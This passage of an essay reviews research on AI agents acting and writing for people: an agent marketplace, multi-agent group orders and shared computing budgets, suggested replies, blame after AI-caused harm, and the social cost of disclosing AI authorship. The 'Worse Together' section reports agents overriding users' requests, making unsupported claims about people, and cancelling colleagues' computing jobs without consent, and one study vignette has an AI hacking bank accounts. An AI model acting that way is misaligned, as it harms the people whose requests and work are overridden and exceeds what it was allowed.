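The stakes were also low. Most items were cheap, the employer had supplied the budget, and people rarely look for signs of affection in talk about second-hand goods. The same colleagues might have reacted very differently to an agent that handled an apology between them. Finally, the participants met to exchange their things, so they could laugh about the cowboy and clear up any misunderstanding in person, as Robb and his buyer eventually did, though they had much more to clear up.

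### If the worse deal comes to light

Suppose the $38 sale of the bike had been the one that counted, and the seller later found out that a stronger model would have got her $65 from the same colleague. The buyer would have gained $27 at her expense, without lying to her and perhaps without knowing it.

In the experiment she would have had little reason to blame him. Anthropic had assigned the models by chance and kept the difference secret, so any resentment would probably have gone to the organizers. People in a real market choose and pay for their agents. A buyer who got the stronger model, knew that his colleague had a weak one and said nothing would look like somebody who had taken advantage of her. That would damage her belief in his goodwill, even if she still thought him honest. (Hiring a better lawyer is normal in a business deal, but most people wouldn't bring one to buy a coworker's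 bike.)

She might also reconsider earlier deals. A loss of $27 is easy to forgive once, but colleagues deal with each other for years, and a small disadvantage can add up unnoticed. Experiments with money between strangers can't show this effect, because strangers have no earlier deals to reconsider.

Anthropic told the participants how the markets had differed only after they had completed the survey, so the survey could not record their reactions. The participants also learned that the real market had used Opus for everybody, so none of them had lost money to a colleague with a better model.

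### When colleagues' agents share one order

An agent in the employees' market could always decline an offer and wait for another. Colleagues also share things they can't walk away from as easily, such as a lunch order or a computing budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four such situations, using 77 scenarios and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The teams produced worse group outcomes in all four situations, even when the agents could message each other. The users were imaginary, so the results cover how agents handle people's requests but not how people react.

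The group orders and bookings are closest to everyday life. Between 4 and 16 users shared a food order with a spending cap, for example, or split the cost of a place to stay. One user had a special request, such as having only a side dish or paying more than an even share so that the others could pay less. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

When a request went unmet, the usual reason was that the agent checked out before reading it. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that made the purchase or reservation. But that agent had seen the message in time in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model. To a person who wanted a side dish and got a full meal, it would look as though a colleague had ignored her.

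Paliskara and colleagues re-ran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1% of these re-runs, compared with 45.5% when they re-ran the orders without the block. Separate agents can even do better than a coordinator. In simulated scheduling at a fully booked clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

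A colleague would find other behavior harder to excuse. In about two thirds to three quarters of the group-order runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing a dish the user had asked for. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of the runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5. Alé's imaginary move may therefore be less unusual than it seems. However, Opus 5 identified these claims in both its own runs and Sonnet 5's, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

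When the agents of several researchers shared an overnight computing budget, those running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario. A manager who looks only at output might therefore prefer the agents that interfere, even though some researchers would find in the morning that a colleague's agent had canceled their work.

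## Suggested replies in live conversation: suspicion and blame

A researcher who finds that a colleague's agent canceled her overnight job could blame the colleague, the agent or both. Nobody knows which she would choose, because the users in those simulations were imaginary. But years earlier, a group based mainly at Cornell University asked real people a similar question after chats in which software suggested short replies they could tap. The experiments tested the simplest kind of assisted message, a picked reply like the one Owen sent Ruth from his phone. They predate ChatGPT, and one used a Google messaging app that no longer exists, but there seem to be few newer experiments with live conversations. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 research review, still relies on this group's work when it contrasts live chats with imaginary scenarios.

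### Cheerful replies and bad guesses

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, recruited 219 pairs of workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each pair had to agree on the three best changes Mechanical Turk could make to deal with unfairly rejected work. They talked in a chat app the researchers built, for about seven minutes and 21 messages on average. The researchers randomly assigned each person, separately from their partner, to see Google's suggested replies or not. Participants didn't know whether their partner had suggested replies, or whether a message they received was one.

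Suggested replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent, and people who had them available sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Afterwards, participants completed a survey with three parts in random order. In one, they rated how cooperative their partner had been. In another, they rated the partner on adjectives such as "kindhearted", and the researchers turned these ratings into scores for affiliation (roughly, warmth and closeness) and dominance. In the third, they read a definition of smart replies, the usual name for such suggestions, and guessed how often their partner had used them.

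People who thought their partner had used many suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative, less warm and more dominant. But partners who actually used more of them were rated as more cooperative and warmer. Both results can hold because people were bad at guessing who used suggested replies. The correlation between guessed and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in the guesses. A person could use suggested replies throughout a chat without being suspected, or be suspected despite typing every word.

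The evidence that using suggested replies helps is stronger than the evidence that being suspected of it hurts, because chance decided who had the suggestions. Hohenstein and colleagues used instrumental variables, which compares people whose partners had suggestions with people whose partners didn't, and divides the difference in their ratings by the difference in how many suggested replies they received. This works only if having suggestions affected the ratings solely through the suggested replies that partners sent. That seems a fair assumption, since people who saw suggestions didn't write noticeably more positive messages of their own. The estimated gain in cooperation ratings was 15.66 points for a partner who sent only suggested replies, compared with one who sent none. The scale combined seven ratings from 1 to 7, so a partner who picked one message in seven from the suggestions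 would have gained about two points.

The researchers didn't assign suspicion at random, so it's unclear whether suspicion caused the lower opinions. Participants may have thought less of a partner because they suspected AI. Or they may have found the partner curt and attributed it to software only when the survey raised the idea, since recipients rarely suspect AI unprompted. The link between suspicion and lower opinions still held after the researchers accounted for how much the partner had used the suggestions.

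The most likely reason that actual use helped is that Google's suggestions were cheerful. People whose partners used more of them wrote more positive messages in return, even when the researchers left the suggested replies out of the count. A second experiment varied the tone. The researchers assigned 291 pairs to chats where both people saw Google's suggestions, a cheerful set, a negative set or none, and told those with suggestions that AI had provided them. The negative set, which included "I don't get it" and "No you are not", made conversations more negative than either of the other sets did, because people tapped the suggestions. The differences almost disappeared when the tapped messages were left out. Conversations with Google's suggestions weren't significantly more positive than conversations with none.

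This second experiment measured the tone of the conversations, not what the partners thought of each other. Still, the two experiments together imply that whoever sets a writing tool's default tone has some influence over how friendly its users seem. The makers of agents have far more of that influence, because an agent writes the whole message.

If the benefit came from the wording, it should carry over to unreviewed messages as long as the recipient doesn't know about the agent, since the recipient sees only the words. But Hohenstein and colleagues excluded six pairs in which suggestions made up more than 75% of the messages, on the grounds that these people hadn't had a meaningful conversation. The same rule would exclude an exchange handled entirely by an agent. The partners were also strangers who interacted for only a few minutes, with no later meeting at which one of them might turn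 out not to know what his messages had said.

### A lifeboat and somebody else to blame

In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2019) studied what happens when a conversation goes wrong. They had 113 students at a US university install either WhatsApp, for ordinary messaging, or Google Allo, which suggested replies. Each student made small talk with a partner for five minutes. The pair then had ten minutes to rank nine people for five places in a lifeboat.

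The partner was a real person who secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script. In some conversations the partner agreed with the student and they finished the list. In the others the partner's replies became sporadic and contrary, with lines such as "That is wrong", and the partner made sure they never agreed. The partner didn't use any of Allo's suggestions, but the scripted lines came from a collection of smart replies that the researchers had used in earlier work, so they may still have sounded like software.

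Afterwards the students divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages that had to add up to 100. Those on WhatsApp could divide it between themselves and their partner, while those on Allo could also give some to the AI. They rated their trust in the partner separately. The table shows averages for the 98 conversations left after the researchers removed outliers. The researchers didn't publish an average for the AI, so its figures here are 100 minus the other two shares.

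| | Failed, WhatsApp | Failed, Allo | Succeeded, WhatsApp | Succeeded, Allo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's responsibility | 83.5% | 64.0% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Student's own responsibility | 16.5% | 20.1% | 51.8% | 48.3% |
| AI's responsibility | Not an option | 15.8% | Not an option | 4.3% |
| Trust in the partner (score) | 1.92 | 3.04 | 4.80 | 5.76 |

When the conversation failed, students gave their partner about 19 points less of the blame on Allo than on WhatsApp, and gave most of the difference to the AI. The average is a little misleading, because some students blamed the AI heavily and many hardly blamed it. After discarding the most extreme answers at both ends, Hohenstein and Jung put the AI's share at 7.5%, which was still clearly above zero, unlike its share in successful conversations. They had predicted nearly the opposite, that AI would lower trust in the partner and increase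 the partner's share of the blame for a failure.

The answer form may have produced part of this result. Adding the AI as a third option takes points away from the other two even if nobody thinks any better of the partner, and the students on WhatsApp couldn't blame the app or the task. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing how mock jurors divide fault when the AI is an option and after the researchers have removed it.

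The trust scores don't have that problem, and they were about a point higher with Allo. But they were also higher after successful conversations, when the students gave the AI almost none of the responsibility, so blaming the AI can't be the whole explanation. Hohenstein and Jung suspect that the cheerful suggestions on the students' own screens put them in a trusting mood. If so, agents' messages probably wouldn't have the same benefit, because the people who receive them see no suggestions. Allo and WhatsApp also differed in other ways, including which company owned them. Each of the four groups had only 24 or 25 conversations.

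It's also unclear which AI the students were blaming. They knew that Allo suggested replies and may have assumed that their partner was using them, but they had also seen suggestions on their own phones. So the experiment shows that people will put some blame on an AI that is present in a failed conversation, but not whether they would blame an AI that wrote the offending message and excuse its user.

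### What a moral crumple zone protects

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system goes wrong, despite having had little control over it. Their reputations suffer while the system's stays intact, much as a car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators relied on a reading that was wrong. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that attention stayed on them even though the control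 room's instruments were misleading and managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters.

Hohenstein and Jung borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" but reversed the roles, so that the AI takes the blame and protects the human partner. An operator who is blamed can lose a job or reputation, but a suggested reply has nothing to lose, so blaming the AI may have no consequences for anyone. That suits the partner better than the person on the other end, who still has an unfinished list and nobody to make up for it.

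Both versions could apply to somebody whose agent sends unreviewed messages. Suppose Owen's agent turns down Ruth's next invitation in a way that offends her. She might blame the agent and forgive Owen, as Hohenstein and Jung would predict. Or she might hold Owen responsible for words he never saw and overlook the company that built the agent, which is Elish's version. Matt Robb experienced something like this when a Meta employee answered his complaint about the keyboard sale by noting that Muse had followed instructions in similar cases. But Owen's position differs somewhat from a plant operator's, because he didn't have to use an agent and could have told it to show him every message.

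### How much blame stays with the person who delegated

Someone who picks a suggested reply has little excuse for what it says, because he read the words and tapped them, but if an AI sends a message he hasn't reviewed, he can truthfully say that he didn't know what was in it. No experiment seems to compare the two cases directly, but several from 2025 and 2026 test how people divide blame when an AI does something harmful on someone's behalf.

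*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied how much the user had decided. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts. The user either told the AI to make money by hacking, told it only to make money, or gave it neither the goal nor the method. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the user less.

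Participants rated the blame of the user who ordered the hacking at 86.7 out of 100, and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. By analogy, Ruth would blame Owen less if he had only told the agent to decline and it had chosen to be rude than if he had asked it to be rude. The ratings probably exaggerate the effect of delegation, though, because ordering a theft is much worse than asking for money. Participants still gave the user about half the maximum blame for an innocent request that the AI had carried out criminally.

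In another of their experiments, people saw the user as less of a cause of the harm when the story also included the AI's developer, but they didn't see the AI as less of a cause. Owen's excuse might therefore work better if he blamed the developer as well as "my agent".

A 2026 experiment on legal decisions found a similar result. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports that as the AI's part in a decision grew from low to high, the responsibility that 300 participants gave the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the responsibility they gave the AI rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenarios described how much authority the human had, so some of the shift may only reflect what participants had been told.

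Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Their four studies, with 1,801 participants, used stories in which a two-member team at a bank made a mistake over loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and it wasn't clear whose fault it was. Participants gave a human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they had to imagine being that human. This was apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, but the result appeared in all four.

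The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the AI with different things. Hohenstein and Jung compared conversations with and without AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. An AI can take some of the blame off a person and still take less than another human would. If so, "my agent sent it" should be a better excuse than none, but a worse one than saying a human assistant sent it. The bank story is an imperfect guide, however, because its human and AI worked side by side, while Owen gives his agent instructions.

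People may also hold someone responsible without punishing them accordingly. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) report an experiment with real money in which evaluators could punish people who had acted selfishly after reading advice. Evaluators held those who had followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished them no more. They punished both groups less than people who had acted selfishly without advice. These decision-makers had read the advice before acting on it, so they are more like someone who approves a bad draft than someone who never saw one. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to read too much into responsibility ratings. For example, Ruth could hold Owen fully responsible for the rude message and still invite him again.

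Blame probably also depends on whether people see the agent as a separate actor or as part of what its user owns. In the experiments covered in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants judged owners and property that can act by itself, and never blamed the property more than its owner. Carro and Lagnado's participants did blame the AI more than its user, but the story they were given presented the AI as a separate actor, not as the user's property. OpenAI markets its dots as an extension of the user, and a recipient who accepts that description has little reason to separate the agent's rudeness from its owner's.

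### Whether anyone believes the excuse

In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) joked in November that "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me" was replacing "the dog ate my homework." The excuse was for emails he hadn't answered, since he doesn't let agents write for him.

Nobody appears to have tested whether recipients believe a sender who blames an agent for a message it sent. They have some reason to doubt the excuse. The experiment *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) found that students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for right answers and blame the AI for wrong ones. People who have noticed this habit in themselves or others will discount the excuse somewhat. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) argues that coworkers can see working with AI as a deliberate way to avoid responsibility.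 If they do, the excuse could make things worse by confirming a colleague's suspicions about why the sender used an agent.

Ruth also can't check Owen's excuse that his agent wrote the rude message. The message would look the same if he had typed it in a bad mood and blamed the agent afterwards. He could show her the agent's record of what it sent, but few people would ask a friend for that. As more people use agents, the excuse will sound more plausible, and more people will be able to use it to lie.

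Even a recipient who is certain that AI was involved may not judge the sender much more kindly. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 280 people to imagine a text from a friend called John about a neighborhood event. Some texts had a label saying that AI had helped write parts of them. When John blamed the participant for a bad outcome, his average warmth rating was 4.08 out of 7 without the label and 4.22 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When he thanked the participant, the label lowered his rating from 5.59 to 4.76. Khadpe and colleagues argue that AI help makes any message weaker evidence of the sender's character, good or bad, and that this explains the protection Hohenstein and Jung found. Their results clearly support this argument only for the thank-you texts, where the label made John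 seem less warm.

John's texts were assisted messages, and participants were fairly generous about why he had used AI. The most common explanation was that he had needed help finding the right words, and very few thought he didn't care about the person he was writing to. Needing help with words can't explain Owen's message to Ruth if he never looked at it, because he wouldn't have been trying to express himself in a conversation he didn't know about.

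Blaming the agent also has a drawback that doesn't appear in experiments with a single message. If Owen tells Ruth that his agent wrote the rude refusal, she will probably wonder whether it also wrote his earlier kind messages, including the one that asked about her mother. He then loses credit for those messages as well as blame for the refusal. This may be worth it after a serious insult, but for a slightly curt reply he might do better to apologize as though he had written it himself.

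He also can't keep using the excuse. The first time, he can say he didn't expect the agent to write anything like that. After that he knows it can happen, and if he still lets it answer Ruth without showing him the messages, she can fairly blame him for that decision.

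## Recipients who are told, not told, or find out

Owen can blame his agent for a rude message only if Ruth knows that he uses one. But telling her lowers her opinion of him, even when the message is kind. The *disclosure penalty* is the fall in a recipient's opinion of the sender when the recipient knows that the same message came from AI. Researchers have measured it in various forms since 2019, but they have only recently begun to study what recipients think when nobody mentions AI.

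In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. Readers who thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles trusted a host less if they believed AI had written that host's profile. When readers believed AI had written all the profiles, no host stood out. According to Khadpe and colleagues' summary of *Will AI console me when I lose my pet?* (Liu and colleagues, 2022), people who emailed invitations and condolences came across as less warm when the emails seemed to have had AI's help. Readers had no reason to think these emails were anything but AI-assisted.

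### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, compared recipients who knew about AI use with recipients who were told nothing about it. In November 2024, they asked 647 people in the US to imagine receiving an email from Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application from a would-be nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst's job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had drafted all four emails, each about 230 words long.

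The study randomly assigned participants to four groups, which were told different things about how the email was written. One group read that Alex had written it without AI, "word by word". Another read that Alex had generated the whole email with a chatbot and changed nothing. A third group had to imagine not knowing which of these was true. The fourth group heard nothing about AI before judging Alex, and the recruitment notice didn't mention it either.

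Participants rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, such as sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar rescaled the ratings so that zero was the average for each email, then averaged the ten traits. In the table, the effect size *d* is the difference from the "word by word" group divided by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

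| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex | Difference from "word by word" (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 | – |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 | 0.07, easily due to chance |
| Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 | 1.69 |

The penalty for known AI use was very large. One participant said they would have been hurt that Alex "was so lazy he used AI" to say thank you. But participants who were told nothing about whether Alex had used AI liked Alex just as much as those who knew Alex had written every word.

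Raising the possibility of AI lowered opinions a little, even though participants learned nothing about Alex in particular. Zhu and Molnar estimated this group's suspicion by assuming that its members averaged the impressions they would have formed if certain either way, weighted by how likely they thought each case was. The group's score lay about a fifth of the way from "word by word" to "chatbot", which implies that they put the chance of AI at 19%. The estimate ranged from 14% for the cover letter to 24% for the nanny's application.

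Zhu and Molnar consider a guess of 19% too trusting, because 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is a little unfair, since someone who did this once in two weeks still wrote nearly everything else unaided. On average, participants had used AI this way on 2.25 of the 14 days, or about 16%, so 19% may be a reasonable guess for a message picked at random. (A polished 230-word email is probably more likely than most to have come from a chatbot.) The group that was told nothing is harder to defend, because it made no allowance for AI in its ratings.

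People also seem most trusting of the people they know best. On average, participants guessed that 42% of the US population had ever used a chatbot for a message to someone, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had.

Seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and less formal messages, such as a social media post about a summer internship, texts apologizing for a canceled dinner and a dating profile (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). The pattern was the same. Participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings. They gave lower ratings on all three when they knew that a chatbot had written the message. People who were told nothing about who wrote the message assumed as much mental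 effort as people who knew the writer was human.

The lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty. This fits the idea that recipients read effort as a sign of care, but the ratings can't establish which judgment came first. A recipient who has decided that a sender is insincere may then rate the effort lower too.

Recipients' own use of AI made little difference. Molnar, in *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was...*, reports that people who used AI at least every other day penalized known AI use slightly less than others did. But when nobody mentioned AI, these frequent users were no more suspicious than people who never used it.

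The chatbot version of Alex's email, which Alex didn't edit, is about as close as these experiments come to an unreviewed message. But Alex had asked for the email and presumably knew what it was about. No participants judged a sender who didn't know the message existed, and they might think even less of such a sender.

The other result, that people who aren't told about AI use don't suspect it, should carry over more easily, because a recipient who sees only the text can't tell whether anyone reviewed it. But it may not last. Both experiments took place before Muse and Dots gave ordinary users an agent with access to their mail. Molnar told Dolan that university instructors already watch for AI, sometimes to the point of paranoia. He and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes or a bad personal experience makes other people suspicious too. Participants also had no further contact with the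 imaginary Alex, so they had no later chance to notice that something was off.

### Learning about it after the first impression

A recipient who finds out that a message involved AI has usually already formed an opinion of the sender, and now has to revise it. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) recreated this with 261 people in Japan in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. Each participant read four texts and rated the author of each. The texts, all written by AI, included an encyclopedia entry, a passage from a novel and a letter to a friend in the hospital. The researchers then told participants what percentage of the text AI had supposedly "generated or edited", a number chosen at random from 0 to 100, highlighted the corresponding sentences, and asked them to rate the author again.

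Opinions fell further as the stated percentage rose, and they fell most for personal messages such as the hospital letter. On seven-point scales, the author of a personal message lost about a third of a point more on trustworthiness and half a point more on caring than the author of a factual one. "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice," wrote one participant who had learned that AI was responsible for 30% of a letter. Ratings of the author's competence fell less for personal messages than for factual ones. That makes sense, since facts matter more in an encyclopedia entry than in a letter from a friend.

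Asking people the same questions before and after giving them one new fact encourages them to change their answers, so the drops may be larger than they would be in real life. The researchers, rather than the writer, also revealed that fact, so the writer could earn no credit for honesty.

Some of Nakano and colleagues' participants learned that a text they had read was 0% AI, and many of them said they now thought more of its author. In Zhu and Molnar's study, however, Alex scored no higher for writing "word by word" than when nobody mentioned how the message was written. The results may differ because most of Nakano and colleagues' participants had probably just seen other texts with AI sentences highlighted. That put them in a similar position to the people who browsed Jakesch's mixed Airbnb profiles. An assurance that a person wrote a message is worth more to readers who have begun to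 doubt it. If agents make such doubt common, people who write their own messages may start to say so, but people whose agents write for them can make the same claim.

Who reveals the AI use also matters. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

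Trust still fell when people used milder wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed what AI produced. Careful review may therefore not satisfy the recipient. An honest user of an agent that sends unreviewed messages would have to admit that nobody had looked at them, which could easily reduce trust even more.

Schilke told Ober that trust drops further when somebody else reveals the AI use, for example after running the text through an AI detector, than when the user discloses it. He called exposure by a third party "the worst possible outcome". In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the two researchers conclude that being open may still be the better policy. They think trust drops in either case because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with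 AI looks less legitimate. Somebody who is exposed also looks as if they had something to hide.

Most of the examples involve professional work, where trust depends largely on judgment and competence. A friend who finds out probably cares less about whether the work was legitimate and more about whether the affection was real. The outcomes probably rank the same way between friends, with trust falling least when the recipient is not told and never finds out, and most when they do find out, but the sizes of the effects could be very different.

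Ruth also wouldn't need a detector, since the missing dessert gave Owen away. A sender who approves a draft knows what it says and can keep up the appearance of having written it, but one who has never seen the message can give himself away the next time he talks to the recipient. Molnar writes that people who use AI in secret face "almost no risk of detection". That is fair when recipients have only the text to go on, but probably too optimistic for someone whose agent makes promises for him.

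### Vanderbilt's condolence email

On February 16, 2023, the equity, diversity and inclusion office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed the college about a shooting at Michigan State University that had killed three students and injured five others. The email urged readers to take care of one another. It included a note in small print near the end that the text was a "paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). Three people had signed the email: Nicole Joseph, an associate dean; Hasina Mohyuddin, an assistant dean; and Chenxi Zhu, a graduate student.

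The office disclosed its use of AI in the email itself, though people often remember this as a case of getting caught. The note came so late and in such small type that a reader could read the whole message as a human expression of sympathy before reaching it. The experience was close to that of Nakano and colleagues' participants, except that these readers were thinking about a real tragedy. One of them, Laith Kayat, had a sister at Michigan State.

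In *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, Perrotta collected students' reactions for the student newspaper. Kayat called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting". Samuel Lu found it hard to take the message seriously because nobody had bothered to express any "genuine thoughts and feelings". Joseph Sexton said it made no difference "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel". Students who talk to a newspaper about an email are likely to be the angriest, so their comments don't show how the average reader felt.

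The text referred to "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been only one, and apart from one mention of Peabody, it could have come from any university. Readers might have forgiven these weaknesses in a hurried human, but once they knew ChatGPT had been used, they could take them as signs that nobody had been paying attention.

Not everyone changed their mind about the administration. Jackson Davis, another student, said the episode was more a "mask-off moment" than a revelation, because he already thought universities put out empty statements whenever something serious happened. He seems to have had little trust in the office to lose, unlike readers who had believed in its goodwill.

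Joseph apologized the next day and called the decision "poor judgment". A day later, she and Mohyuddin stepped back from their posts while the college investigated, and both had been reinstated by mid-April (The Vanderbilt Hustler, 2023).

Vanderbilt's email about the Michigan State shooting was an assisted message for the people who signed it. Somebody in the office had asked ChatGPT for the text and added a note crediting it, so at least one of the signers had presumably read the email. But Camilla Benbow, the dean of the college, says in CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* that the email skipped the usual layers of review and that her office never saw it. She still described it as a communication from "my administration" and said she was deeply troubled by its lack of empathy. People whose agents write for them can likewise have to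 answer for messages they would have stopped if they had seen them.

Doubt also spread to messages unrelated to the office. Perrotta's newspaper asked the university whether ChatGPT had written other official statements. It also used OpenAI's detector to check an email the dean of students had sent about the same shooting. The detector rated the email as unlikely to be AI-generated, and Joseph's apology as very unlikely. These ratings were weak evidence, because OpenAI said at the time that the tool correctly flagged only 26% of AI-written text. A university spokesperson said the university did not use AI to generate messages, although the office had just used ChatGPT for one.

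It's impossible to know what would have happened without the note in small print. If Zhu and Molnar are right about ordinary readers, most people at Peabody would have suspected nothing, especially in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. If somebody had leaked the truth later, the anger would probably have been worse. An administrator who wanted to avoid Joseph's trouble could have concluded either that the office should have written the email itself or that it should have left out the note.

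### How a label changes what a message proves

Knowing that AI helped could lower Ruth's opinion of Owen in two ways. She might take it as a bad sign, because a friend who cared would have written to her himself, or she might learn less about him from his kind words. Khadpe and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two experiments with 399 people, using the texts from John about a neighborhood event. If an AI label is a bad sign, it should make John look worse whatever he writes, but if it only weakens the evidence, an unkind text should also count less against him.

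In the first experiment, 119 people read either an apology from John or a text blaming them, with or without the label. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like that, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the text doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones, and a higher score means it suggests the writer is warm.

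Without the label, the apology scored 0.75 and the text with the blame scored 0.39. With the label, both scored 0.50. A note about help with "parts" of a short text apparently made the text useless as evidence of John's character. The drop for the apology was clear, but the rise for the blame was small enough to be due to chance.

In the second experiment, with 280 people, the label made John seem less warm when he said thank you but barely changed how he came across when he blamed the participant. It also lowered his warmth rating after an apology, from 5.83 to 4.75 out of 7. His rating after a brag went from 4.08 to 4.31, which, like the change after blame, could be chance. On average, John's warmth rating was about 1.6 points higher for the kind texts than for the unkind ones without the label, but only about 0.5 points higher with it, so the label reduced the effect of his tone by roughly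 two thirds. The label also lowered his average competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09, so participants didn't treat AI help as neutral in every respect.

The score in the first experiment follows the same logic as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose Ruth has 200 new acquaintances, half of them warm and half cold, and can't tell which is which. Each has some reason to send her a kind note. 80% of the warm people send one, but only 30% of the cold people do, because writing one is a chore if you don't mean it. Ruth gets 80 notes from warm people and 30 from cold ones, so a kind note raises the chance that its sender is warm from 50% to 80/110, or 73%.

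AI makes kind notes easier to write. Suppose Ruth has 100 warm acquaintances and 100 cold ones, and the cold ones now send a kind note with probability 0.6, while the warm ones still send one with probability 0.8. She gets 80 notes from warm people and 60 from cold ones, so the chance that a note comes from a warm person is only 80/140, or 57%. If every acquaintance has an agent that sends the same sort of note regardless of what its user is like, she gets 200 notes and can't tell from them who is warm.

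| | Warm people who send a kind note | Cold people who send one | Chance of warmth after a note | Chance of warmth after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody writes unaided | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 73% | 22% |
| AI makes notes easier for cold people | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 57% | 33% |
| Agents write for everybody | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | Nobody is silent |

In this invented example, warm people lose out if Ruth knows about AI and adjusts, because her estimate of the chance that a note's sender is warm falls from 73% to 57%, even for senders who have never used AI. If she doesn't adjust, as Zhu and Molnar's results suggest, she still puts the chance at 73% when it is really 57%. Cold people then get credit for warmth they don't have, and she is wrong about her correspondents more often than she thinks. Silence, which used to be fairly strong evidence that somebody didn't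 care, also becomes less informative, because once many cold people send notes, warm people make up a larger share of those who stay silent.

When the text of a message carries no information about the sender, the recipient can judge only by the sender's choice to let an agent write it. Suppose Ruth has 100 warm acquaintances and 100 cold ones, and 20 of the warm ones and 40 of the cold ones would have an agent write a thank-you note. If she learns that an acquaintance did this, the chance that the person is warm falls from 50% to 20/60, or 33%. The chance would stay at 50% if warm and cold people were equally likely to delegate, as they may well be when the message only confirms a dentist's appointment. Delegation counts against the sender only if Ruth thinks warm people are less likely to delegate that kind of message.

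This may explain why Khadpe and colleagues' participants were so much gentler than Zhu and Molnar's. John had help with parts of a text, which most people attributed to something other than not caring. Alex had AI write an entire email and changed nothing, and people called Alex lazy and insincere. John's text looks like weaker evidence of goodwill, while Alex's email looks more like evidence against it. Having an agent thank people under a standing rule is closer to what Alex did, but goes further, because the user doesn't even decide that a particular person deserves thanks.

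Agents don't write alike for everyone, because some users give them instructions about tone, as Mark did in Anthropic's market. But Ruth can't tell from a "written by AI" label whether Owen gave such instructions or read the message. If she treats all labeled messages the same, he gets no credit for reviewing his and may stop doing it.
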